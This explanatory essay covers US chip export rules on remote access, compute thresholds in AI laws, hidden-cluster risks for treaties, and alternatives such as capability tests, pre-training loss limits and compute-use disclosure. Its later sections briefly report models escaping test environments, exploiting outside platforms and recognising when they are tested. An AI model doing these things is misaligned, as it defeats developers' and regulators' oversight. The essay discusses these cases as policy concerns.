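For years, American law treated remote access to chips as a service, not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* dates this position to January 2009, when BIS advised that its export rules did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. BIS confirmed the advice in 2014, when few people expected rented computers to matter much for security. Under that reading, a cloud company could let a Chinese customer use chips it could not have shipped to that customer.

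Chinese companies got around the controls by renting remote access to chips. iFlyTek, a speech-recognition company on the American blacklist, rented access to Nvidia's A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't import the chips.

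Chinese companies could also own chips abroad. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system drawn up under President Biden, it became unclear whether foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that they did. Nobody has established how many chips these subsidiaries bought in the intervening year, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance didn't require data centres to stop using those chips, so, as in the model, closing the route stopped growth but didn't reduce the installed base.

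Unlike a company that owns its chips, one that rents compute loses it the day the data centre's owner ends the contract. Renting makes it easier to get around a ban on chip shipments, but it also exposes the customer to a much faster cut-off than an oil importer faces, since the importer can draw on stored oil. This is an argument for letting Chinese companies rent from data centres that the United States can influence instead of pushing them to build their own. The argument against is that they can keep any models they have already trained.

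### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its approach with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

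One of the rule's two main new licence requirements covers shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report their shipments. The reports must be monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

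The other licence requirement covers chips for any overseas data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies to subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Exporters need the licence if they know the chips will serve such customers, and BIS will decide applications case by case.

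Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP measures a chip's speed in a way that allows for the precision of its arithmetic:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × length of each number in bits

An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it does half as many operations on numbers twice as long, and the result is the same. The threshold is therefore:

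12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

TechPowerUp's *U.S. Cracks Down on China Renting AI GPUs Through Overseas Data Centers* gives a slightly rounder figure of 750 H100s, or about 330 of the newer B200s. The abandoned Diffusion Rule, which used the same unit, would have allowed many countries 790 million TPP each. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates that to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip.

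A company with 760 H100s could do a lot of useful work but would struggle to train a leading model. Those chips would take about five months to repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run, though they could run around 20,000 agents on the finished model.

Several details of the rule make it harder to evade:

- The limit applies to linked data centres as if they were one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a networked cluster between two buildings.
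- It also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if their current owner took no part in the original export.
- Indirect access counts. TechPowerUp gives the example of a cloud reseller that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company.

Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. Otherwise they may be denied American chips in future. This goes further than the guidance in May because it can end the use of chips that are already installed, which an oil exporter cannot do with oil it has delivered.

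Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt. But chips can be switched from one use to another, so a data centre that claims the exemption would have to show that its customer isn't also using them to train a language model.

The rule still controls computing indirectly, through the export and transfer of hardware. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access itself, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the bill is also meant to cover foreign customers' use of data centres inside the United States.

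Because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group, a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s at each of 20 unconnected sites. Those 14,000 scattered chips would be poor for training one large model but good for running one. Customers can also hide their ownership behind shell companies. BIS expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but a small operator in Brazil may not be able to trace an owner through several countries, and may not want to lose a client that pays well.

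There won't be evidence on whether the rule works for some time. If the rule works, demand from Chinese companies should move from overseas data centres to chips inside China, and the price of renting Huawei's chips should rise.

### Does the leverage last?

Supporters of the controls expect their effects to compound. In the model, the number of chips the target country has, as a fraction of its rival's, falls by more than half every year. A country with fewer chips also earns less from selling AI, so it has less to spend on the next generation. Limits on chipmaking machines slow the growth of the target's domestic chip supply, and they remain useful for longer than limits on any particular chip.

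Critics reply that controls give the target a strong reason to replace what it can't buy. Rhodium Group's *All In*, which covers the tighter rules of October 2023, describes American policy as a bet that time and innovation favour the United States, even as China speeds up its search for substitutes. Chinese AI companies that once would have bought only Nvidia's chips now help Huawei find faults and improve its software.

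In April 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. On this view, sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips and pay for American research. Nvidia would profit from the sales, but the argument about dependence still deserves an answer. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that selling H200s gives China high-end chips it wouldn't otherwise have and so helps it build better models. China's own limits on H200 imports also weaken Huang's case, since China seems unwilling to become dependent on American chips even when the United States allows the sales. China had made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, well before the controls, so the controls have sped up an existing policy.

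Oil exporters lost leverage in this way after 1973. High prices made it worthwhile to drill in Alaska and the North Sea, carmakers built more efficient cars, and power stations switched to coal and nuclear energy. OPEC's share of world oil production fell from about half in 1973 to under a third by 1985, though the exporters never lost all their power.

For chips, the outcome depends on whether China's output grows faster than everyone else's. Say China starts by making s times as much new computing power each year as its rival, and that its output grows h-fold a year while the rival's grows g-fold. It then matches the rival's annual output after:

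years = ln(1 / s) / ln(h / g)

If s is 5%, the estimate for Huawei against Nvidia, and g is 2.5, the recent growth in new compute worldwide, Chinese output would catch up in a little over four years by growing fivefold a year, or in more than six by growing fourfold. It would never catch up if it grew 2.5-fold or less, and McGuire's forecast implies growth below that rate. The forecast could prove wrong if China rapidly expanded its factories or if Western demand for AI chips collapsed.

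China can also retaliate, and some of its exports are more like oil than chips are, because buyers need a constant supply. Carmakers, for example, need new rare-earth magnets for every vehicle they build. When China began requiring licences for these magnets in April 2025, Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May. China could stop production sooner than the United States could, even though the United States had more valuable technology to withhold. China announced much broader controls in October, and within weeks the two governments agreed to suspend several of their new restrictions for a year.

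The value of export controls depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. To someone who expects AI to transform military power by 2028, delaying China by a year or so could be decisive, even if China is making excellent chips by 2035. Someone who expects the change to take decades should worry more about losing the Chinese market and creating a competitor to Nvidia. From 2022 to 2026, there was a large gap in chips and a small gap in models, and China's chip industry grew under the controls. Both people would expect these results, so the evidence so far can't settle their disagreement.

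## How long rules based on training compute stay useful

The November 2026 export rule depends on how much hardware a data centre offers its customers. Laws on AI safety more often use a compute threshold, which is based on how much computing went into training a model. Legislators wanted to supervise the most capable models without testing every model first, and for years the models with the most training compute were usually the most capable. A developer can also work out a model's training compute before training starts.

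But better algorithms let dangerous models slip under a fixed threshold, while growing budgets push ordinary ones over it.

### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lower of the two main thresholds. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", unless the developer can persuade the European Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, by inspecting models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk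 uses of AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that October.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review. They must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

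New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP as well and takes effect in January 2027. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A compute threshold can separate models of similar strength. Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold of 10^25, while DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3.3 × 10^24, is below it. Neither is above California's threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if it judges the model capable enough.

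Crossing these thresholds isn't very expensive by the standards of large companies. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 operations take about 7 million H100-hours, which would have cost $19 million at the mid-October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour. Ten times as many operations would have cost $190 million.

### Why a threshold works better for uranium

Nuclear inspectors also rely on thresholds, and theirs have lasted for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need to make a first bomb. Physics sets the scale, because a chain reaction grows only if enough neutrons from splitting atoms hit other atoms before they escape through the surface. For a bare sphere of nearly pure uranium-235, that takes about 50 kilograms. Surrounding the metal with material that reflects neutrons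 can reduce this to about 15 kilograms, and compressing the metal with explosives reduces it further.

Skill matters in bomb-making too. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that an experienced designer would need only about an eighth of the IAEA's quantities. They urged the agency to lower its figures, but it kept them. The gap they described was eightfold after 50 years of weapons design. If training methods improve threefold a year, the compute needed for a given AI capability falls eightfold in less than two years.

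Uranium is also easier to check than training compute. An inspector can weigh it, sample it to measure its enrichment, and seal the container. An inspector can tell from a finished AI model's file how many parameters it has, but not how much text its developers used or how many operations they ran, so a regulator has to rely mostly on the developer's records.

### How capable models slip under a fixed threshold

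Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today, and better algorithms reduce the compute it needs by a factor of a each year. The time until 10^25 FLOP is enough is:

years = ln(10) / ln(a)

| Efficiency gain per year (a) | Years until 10^25 FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

Which row to use depends on which developers the law is meant to cover. If a government is worried that a dangerous capability will spread from one leading company to dozens of others, the 16-fold rate is the relevant one, because it was measured for developers who are catching up. The slower rates are better guides if the government mainly wants to supervise the first model with a new capability, though even that model may take fewer operations to train than legislators expected.

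Laws also take time to come into force. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, two years before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it fell ninefold in that time, or 36-fold if the annual rate was sixfold.

Regulators don't always have to lower a threshold when a capability comes to need less training compute, though. A model that could find security flaws in common software would be most dangerous when only a few people had it and nobody had fixed the flaws. Two years later, after defenders had used similar models to fix them, an equally capable model trained with less compute might do little harm. Uranium doesn't become less dangerous in this way, since a bomb built to a 1945 design would still destroy a city.

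### How ordinary models rise above it

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with 90% confidence in each range. The number of new models above each threshold also grows every year. Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025.

Cheaper computing contributes to this growth. If the cost of an operation falls by 23% a year, a training run that costs $19 million today will cost less than $9 million in three years. By then many companies far from the frontier will be able to afford one. If the same legal duties apply to all of them, a regulator will spend much of its time on models that are ordinary for their time.

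Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. But such a threshold rises, while one that tracks a fixed capability has to fall. Suppose the largest run today takes 10^27 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, and algorithms improve threefold a year:

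| Type of threshold | Today | In two years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| A constant level of capability | 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest training run | 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |

After two years, the last two thresholds differ by a factor of 225. Legislators therefore have to choose between supervising every model with a particular dangerous capability and supervising only the few most capable models. A fixed threshold eventually does neither well, because dangerous models can fall below it and many unremarkable ones exceed it.

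### What the count leaves out

A different threshold wouldn't solve every problem, because training methods have changed since legislators chose to measure training compute. Epoch AI, writing with policy staff from Google DeepMind, notes that pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act. Such laws regulate Google DeepMind, so it has an interest in the argument, but there is other evidence for the examples. Epoch AI describes three kinds of problem.

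A FLOP count gives every operation equal weight, but some operations add much more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably based on its earlier model GPT-4o, with extra training in reasoning that likely used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. That training, together with more time to think before answering, raised scores from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI estimates that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have barely changed the scores.

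Similarly, DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. When Epoch AI wrote its analysis, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. If that pace continued, reasoning would soon become the largest part of training and total compute would rise quickly too, but a model can improve a great deal before then.

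Developers also use compute that the law may not count. In distillation, for example, training the large "teacher" model might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP and training the small "student" 5 × 10^24. Most rules count only the student's own training compute, so the student is below the EU threshold even though much of its ability comes from a model above it. Meta trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly by distillation. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, covered some distilled models as well as models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

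Models can also write training text for other models. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating this text took about a quarter of the pre-training compute. The AI Act counts this compute, but Biden's order didn't. Neither approach settles how to count compute for a model that filters data, designs practice tasks or grades another model's answers. OpenAI researchers credited a strong grading model for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The rules Epoch AI examined don't count the compute used to build these grading models.

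The last problem is that a model becomes more capable after training when its developer gives it a web browser, a place to run code or more time to work. Claude Code, for example, made an existing Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to tools. The training compute stayed the same, so a threshold based on it doesn't capture the improvement.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has said that most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, which gives regulators a reason to doubt a threshold set at that level. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes the statement, made on 4 December, to Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. His co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same and added that outsiders had overestimated the compute Anthropic needs. According to backslashN, the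 figures include post-training, so these models stay below California's 10^26 threshold even though the state counts reinforcement learning.

McCandlish thinks a 10^26 threshold can miss powerful models. According to IT之家, he said the rules had already missed an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, because they relied on this threshold. SB 53 could easily leave such gaps because it defines catastrophic risks and reportable incidents in terms of frontier models, those above 10^26. A company needs only one such model to count as a frontier developer, but an incident with one of its smaller models may fall outside those definitions.

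When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. It expects the lower threshold to bring more of its own models under the rule than of most competitors', because it believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic can't see its competitors' figures, so it may be wrong. Still, a rule likely to cover more of its own models is not the most self-serving one it could have recommended.

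Lowering the threshold tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, would help for a while. If training efficiency tripled each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when SB 53 took effect would still need more than 10^25 until early 2028. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the compute needed would fall below the new threshold in spring 2027.

The disclosure is also limited as evidence, because it covers most but not all of one company's released models and doesn't give a figure for each. Kaplan's charts include three models, from August, September and November, that Anthropic had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. The statement is about released models, so these three could be above 10^26.

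### Can a treaty rely on watching large clusters?

Some proposals for an international slowdown of AI assume that dangerous training needs huge clusters, so inspectors can concentrate on those. One of them, called Plan A, would make companies share their algorithmic advances openly, on the reasoning that nobody could use the advances for frontier training without a monitored cluster. BackslashN considers Anthropic's figures bad news for this plan, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon become dangerous. Another commenter in the same discussion concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause couldn't last as long.

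Performing 10^26 operations in a year takes about 7,900 H100s at 40% utilisation, and these chips draw about 10 megawatts, excluding cooling. A tenth of the operations would take about 790 chips and one megawatt. Many ordinary factories use more electricity than that, so power use and satellite photographs wouldn't reveal the smaller cluster.

The next table shows how long algorithms would have to keep improving before a hidden cluster could train a given model in a year:

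| Hidden cluster | FLOP the model needs today | Years at a = 3 | Years at a = 6 | Years at a = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 10^26 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 H100s | 10^27 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 H100s | 10^26 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 100 H100s | 10^27 | 6.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

The second and fourth rows matter because, as Vladimir Nesov argues in reply to backslashN, the most dangerous capabilities may need more compute than most Claude models did. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods available later in 2026 can achieve the same result with about a third of the compute. On those guesses, training a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP, and matching Fable 5.2 would take more. Nesov inferred these figures from prices and hardware, so they could be far off.

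But a tenfold higher requirement adds only about two years if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and only ten months at the fastest rate in the table. A treaty that depends on cluster size therefore needs a way to slow the spread of better algorithms, or inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller clusters.

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 is meant to do both. It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of clusters with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, and restrict research that makes training more efficient. Sixteen H100s running for a year at 40% utilisation perform about 2 × 10^23 operations. If training efficiency tripled each year, such a cluster could train a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today in five to six years' time. It would take longer if the restrictions on research worked.

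Limits on research into training methods would be hard to enforce. Barnett's catalogue of training innovations suggests that researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight H100s. Inspectors would have to find research that fits in one server, which is much harder than finding a data centre the size of a warehouse. Keeping advances secret is easier than preventing them, but it removes the openness that Plan A's supporters wanted.

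### The case for a cheap first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) argues that a government should use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and then use other evidence to decide what the developer must do. Epoch AI reaches a similar view. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the unit is the same for every company. The most capable models will probably continue to come from the developers that spend the most.

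A compute threshold can miss some dangerous models and still be worth having. Suppose, as an invented example, that developers release 2,000 models in a year, 20 of them are dangerous, and a regulator has the staff to examine 30. If it picks at random, it will probably find none of the 20. If a threshold selects 30 models, including 14 dangerous ones, the regulator finds those 14 and misses six. Critics therefore need to compare a threshold with what a regulator could do without one.

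The filter also takes very little work to apply. A developer already knows how many chips it used and for how long, so it can calculate its training compute mostly by multiplication. Small developers, who make up most of the industry, can see at once, without hiring lawyers, that they are far below the threshold.

Defenders add that governments can change the thresholds. The Commission can amend the EU threshold without going through the full legislative process. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The recommendations should reflect new technology, research and international standards, but the legislature can ignore them.

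If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a threshold reviewed yearly will be three times too high by the time of each review, even if the last review set it perfectly. To keep it less than twice as high as it should be, regulators would have to review it every seven or eight months, or every four or five months if the compute needed fell sixfold a year.

Legislators could instead write a yearly reduction into the law, but they would have to decide when the reductions should end. A threshold of 10^26 operations that fell by two-thirds each year would reach 10^23 after a little over six years. At the October 2026 rental price, 10^23 operations cost about $190,000, so the law would cover university laboratories and small start-ups.

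Updating the threshold only helps if the compute it counts still includes the work that makes models better. The department has to consult the scientific literature, but a few companies hold the most useful evidence. Outsiders learned more about the 10^26 threshold from Anthropic's disclosure than from years of estimates. A law requiring developers to report training compute privately, split between pre-training, reinforcement learning and generating data, would give regulators a much better basis for changing the threshold.

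### Testing what models can do

Capability tests avoid the erosion problem. If a model can break into a well-defended network, a test can show that, regardless of whether training took 10^24 or 10^27 FLOP. But a test can miss an ability that the testers failed to bring out.

A model's test results depend partly on how much compute it can use. *More compute, more capability*, by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that most tests cap the compute available to an AI agent, and that agents solve harder tasks when the cap is raised. Raising the cap also seems to change how fast the frontier of AI capability advances. Modest caps had already led the institute to underestimate what models could do in cyber security. A criminal or government trying to break into a particular network might spend thousands of dollars on the attempt, so a test that stops after ten dollars of compute gives false reassurance.

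Testers can also miss dangers they haven't thought of. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects coming models to have new capabilities and says "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing them, which would make good behaviour in a test less informative.

Tests also come late, because a company can't fully test a model until much of its training is done. By then its staff may be using the model, or someone may have stolen it. A rule based on a compute threshold can require security measures before training begins. Tests and thresholds therefore work better together, and regulators can use compute to decide which models need expensive tests and which developers need protection against theft.

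### Duties on companies

A government can also regulate developers instead of individual models. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, according to You, while most of its released models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Much of the added spending must have gone to experiments and serving customers. A rule for the whole company applies to all this work, and a developer can't escape it by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones.

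SB 53 is partly a law of this kind. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the AI policy institute GovAI, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while giving government bodies the power to check. This suits a field where companies know much more than officials, but a government that relies on companies' plans may learn that a plan is bad only after it has failed.

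California may soon go further. In November 2026 an official report recommended that the state set minimum standards for all AI companies, require continuing outside oversight, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to build its own successors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced these recommendations, which are not yet binding, after dozens of incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

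Rules based on a company's size can miss developers that look small by the chosen measure. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product can train a leading model without reaching $500 million in revenue. A test based on research spending would cover the start-up, but not someone who downloads a published model and cheaply trains it to be dangerous. SB 53 still uses the compute threshold as well as the revenue test, so a rich company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer under the law.

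### Limits on pre-training loss

OpenAI has proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how many operations trained it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by the loss of their models after pre-training. The measure, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, is:

log-perplexity = − average of ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

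A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-4o scores about 0.904, equivalent to giving each correct token about 40%.

Pachocki suggests that companies agree on "common limits" based on this and other measurements. They would not train models beyond a limit until researchers had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.70 and 0.68, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

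Unlike a compute threshold, this limit doesn't weaken as pre-training methods improve. A developer who learns to reach 0.70 with a tenth of the operations still reaches 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reaction expressing a similar view, that the measure is "directionally much better than just compute" because so much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently.

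OpenAI's data also shows how quickly models could reach such limits. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop in log-perplexity from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about 11 months at the old rate but about seven weeks at the new one, which leaves little time to agree on what to do next.

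Anthropic responded with its own loss data and three objections, which oaoage summarises. The first, described earlier, is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. Second, developers can change the measured loss by changing how they arrange the training or the format of the test. Third, a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

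Companies also can't compare their scores directly, because each splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.90. If the other splits it into 125, its model scores 0.72 and appears much closer to the limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove most of this difference, as long as everyone used the same text.

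Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that assigns the letter Z a probability of zero, so it never produces one. Its perplexity is infinite, so it passes any limit. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also have honest reasons to change what they train models to predict.

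Larsen and colleagues also worry that discoveries companies can't use under the limit would pile up, and that a thief or a company that broke the agreement could exploit them all at once. They think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still support the proposal because it would slow progress for a time and create a standard that companies could later improve. They would prefer a version that also limited research into better pre-training.

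Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool. Anthropic wants to combine measures of general capability, how well models can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A combination is harder to manipulate than a single number, but it would give companies more measures to disagree about.

### Publishing how companies use their compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes tracking what companies do with all their chips. Each company would log its computing jobs, convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. About every two weeks, it would publish the share of compute used for each category, and an outside auditor would check the figures. The auditor could review a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as not improving capabilities.

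To slow AI development, a company would move chips from research to other work. In one illustration, the share of compute used to improve capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. This plan is easier to accept than leaving chips idle because the company would keep earning money from them. Unlike a threshold for single training runs, it also covers experiments, where most algorithmic advances begin.

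This approach depends heavily on companies honestly classifying how they use compute. A company could describe a capability experiment as safety research, or run it on chips that belong to someone else. Answers to customers' questions can also become training data, so serving customers isn't entirely separate from research. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method wouldn't hold up against a company determined to cheat. They think extra audit measures could keep the error to about 6%, though no company has tried them at this scale.

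The published shares can also hide growth. Suppose a company cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute while its number of chips doubles every year. After about 21 months, it will use as many chips for that research as it did before the cut, and better algorithms will have made each chip more productive. The disclosure would still show 20%, so an agreement would have to limit the amount of research compute as well as the share.
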